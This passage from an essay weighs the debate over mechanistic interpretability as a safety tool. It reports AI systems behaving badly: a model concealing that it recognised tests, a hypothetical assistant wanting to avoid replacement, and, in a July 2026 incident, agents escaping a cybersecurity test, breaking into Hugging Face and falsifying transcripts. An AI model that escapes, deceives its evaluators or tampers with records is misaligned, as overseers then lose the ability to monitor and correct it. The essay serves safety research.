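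Several later results count against this. Researchers used the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's weight-sparse model to predict failures they hadn't yet seen. Anthropic used steering to estimate how much Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depended on recognising tests. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they backed up these findings with other methods.

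Interpretability can also help check other safety methods. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and studying individual neurons helped show how. A low score on a test of that knowledge wouldn't show whether a method had hidden it or removed it.

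But it is still hard to do better than prompting. Just talking to the model revealed many of its odd habits in Anthropic's hidden-objective exercise, and the strongest evidence about Mythos 5's attack came from replaying its decisions.

Another of Segerie's objections remains strong. Quoting the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, he points out that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception at any given moment. A model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle. An investigator who read the suspect assistant's activations during an ordinary conversation might therefore find nothing, however good the tools were. The company could stage situations in which the assistant seems about to be replaced and read its activations then, but someone would have to think of the right situations.

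Hendrycks doubts that researchers can explain complex systems from their parts, and he advises putting fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability. In a comment under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, he thanked Nanda for changing course openly and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of his 2021 list of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety. His early doubts about full decomposition now seem justified, although DeepMind's change of course is one team's judgement and doesn't prove that the aim was impossible.

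Chris Potts, the Stanford researcher who replied to sceptics in 2025, expects neural networks to be easier to understand than living things. Even if he is right, a company can't infer from that how much it can rely on interpretability tools next year. Nanda and colleagues list Potts among the people who made some of their arguments before they did, so he isn't simply on the ambitious side.

Yogesh, a critic of DeepMind's approach, distinguishes between understanding a model and improving a measured result in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. Work with a model's internals is slow and expensive, but under DeepMind's approach it competes with simpler methods that are faster and cheaper. Yogesh expects the surviving projects to be those that raised a score, whether or not they taught anyone anything. He uses the natural-language autoencoder (NLA) as an example because its descriptions are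 untraceable and sometimes false.

NLAs do badly on the first criterion. Yogesh is less convincing about the second, because agents with an NLA outperformed the alternatives in Anthropic's auditing exercise, a measured result with a clear connection to safety.

DeepMind's researchers have a partial answer to the wider criticism, because a test task can measure understanding. For example, the task might be to find a hidden goal, or to predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from acting deceptively. But understanding counts on these tasks only if it is useful quickly, so research that needs five years to produce its first prediction would still score badly. A commenter on the post raised this objection, imagining Newton or Darwin having to predict the uses of their theories before inventing them. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. Nanda and colleagues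 agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but think too many already do.

| Who | Main reason | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues (DeepMind) | Full reverse-engineering looks out of reach, and partial understanding has been useful | Choose safety problems, measure progress on test tasks, try simple methods first |
| Gao (OpenAI) | Safety methods that nobody understands may fail without warning | Keep aiming for full understanding, with stricter measures |
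| Lindsey (Anthropic) | Models already misbehave, and their written reasoning may reveal less | Put monitoring and investigations first, and continue basic science |
| Segerie | Other methods usually work better | Put more effort into preventing deception and into theory |
| Hendrycks | Large models are complex systems, and years of work have achieved little | Scale down, and study high-level patterns |
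| Yogesh | Chasing measured results crowds out understanding | Commit to one aim or the other |

### Where the disagreements come from

Researchers disagree partly about how soon interpretability needs to produce results. Nanda and colleagues want results within about ten years, and especially value work that is useful within two to five, because they think very powerful AI could arrive that soon. A supporter of ambitious research replied to Gao's essay that a "promising" approach is one that could produce something useful after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If dangerous systems arrive in three years, such an approach will be too late unless AI speeds it up enormously. But the pragmatic methods might also stop working by then, because those systems could be very different from current models.

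People also differ in how reliable they need a method to be. A method that finds 60 percent of hidden goals would be useless for certifying that the suspect assistant has none, but it would be valuable as a warning system if it raised few false alarms. Nanda doesn't expect any method to be highly reliable against AI far more intelligent than people, so he wants several layers of protection. No pragmatic method will satisfy someone who insists on a guarantee, which leaves them with either Gao's programme or something like ARC's.

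The value of partial understanding depends on which part of the model produces the dangerous behaviour. Nanda and colleagues think a model has some clear structure, which accounts for the main features of its behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect its performance. They are willing to leave these rules unexplained. That would be fine if the assistant's wish to avoid replacement were part of the clear structure, as test recognition seems to have been in Sonnet 4.5. If it came from a few obscure rules that matter on one prompt in a million, partial understanding would probably miss it. Nobody knows which is more likely, and the question seems to deserve more research than it gets.

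The case for interpretability also depends on how well the alternatives work. The AI Security Institute notes that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood, so nobody has a reliable standard to compare interpretability against.

An incident in July 2026 shows how hard the comparison can be. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Investigators from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research relied on about 1,300 transcripts. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) found no mention of interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's own. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that OpenAI's researchers couldn't either.

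OpenAI says its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That suggests the company could have prevented the attack without looking inside the model. But METR found that the agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. The changes were small, and METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones. Records of the model's activations would have given investigators a second source of evidence, although nobody knows how much they would have learned from it.

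### Why a likely failure can still be worth funding

Nanda still leads interpretability research, although he considers its most ambitious vision "probably dead", according to podcast host Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Nanda as saying that helping with the systems that come before superintelligence "would be enough to justify investment".

The same reasoning can apply to full understanding. Suppose that one group pursues it while another tries to build better monitors, and that we can measure the benefits of success in the same units. All the numbers here are invented:

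| | Full understanding | Better monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 40 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 60% |
| Value of success | 1,000 | 30 |
| Expected value | 50 | 18 |
| Chance with ten more researchers | 5.2% | 70% |
| Expected value added by those ten | 2 | 3 |

Full understanding will fail 19 times out of 20, but its expected value is higher, both in total and per researcher. So the fact that it will probably fall short doesn't mean it deserves less effort. Hendrycks's advice needs a stronger premise, such as a much lower chance of success. If the chance were 0.1 percent, the expected value of full understanding would be only 1, and moving most of the hundred researchers elsewhere would make sense. The value of success would also be lower if it helped developers build dangerous AI faster, as Segerie fears.

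The last row shows why DeepMind's advice could still be right. Ten new researchers would add more by working on monitors, even though full understanding is worth more overall. Nanda and colleagues think the next researcher to join the field would probably do more good on practical problems, but they don't think ambitious research should stop.

But if those ten people raised the chance of full understanding to 5.5 percent instead of 5.2, they would add 5 units and should work on full understanding. Nobody can estimate such small differences, so researchers often look at how crowded each area is. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that pragmatic interpretability has the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people, while Shallow Review's *Reverse engineering* page gives 100 to 200 for attempts to reverse-engineer models. These figures date from before Anthropic announced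 its new priorities, and they depend on how the reviewers classified each project. DeepMind's researchers say it is "pretty hard to tell" whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded.
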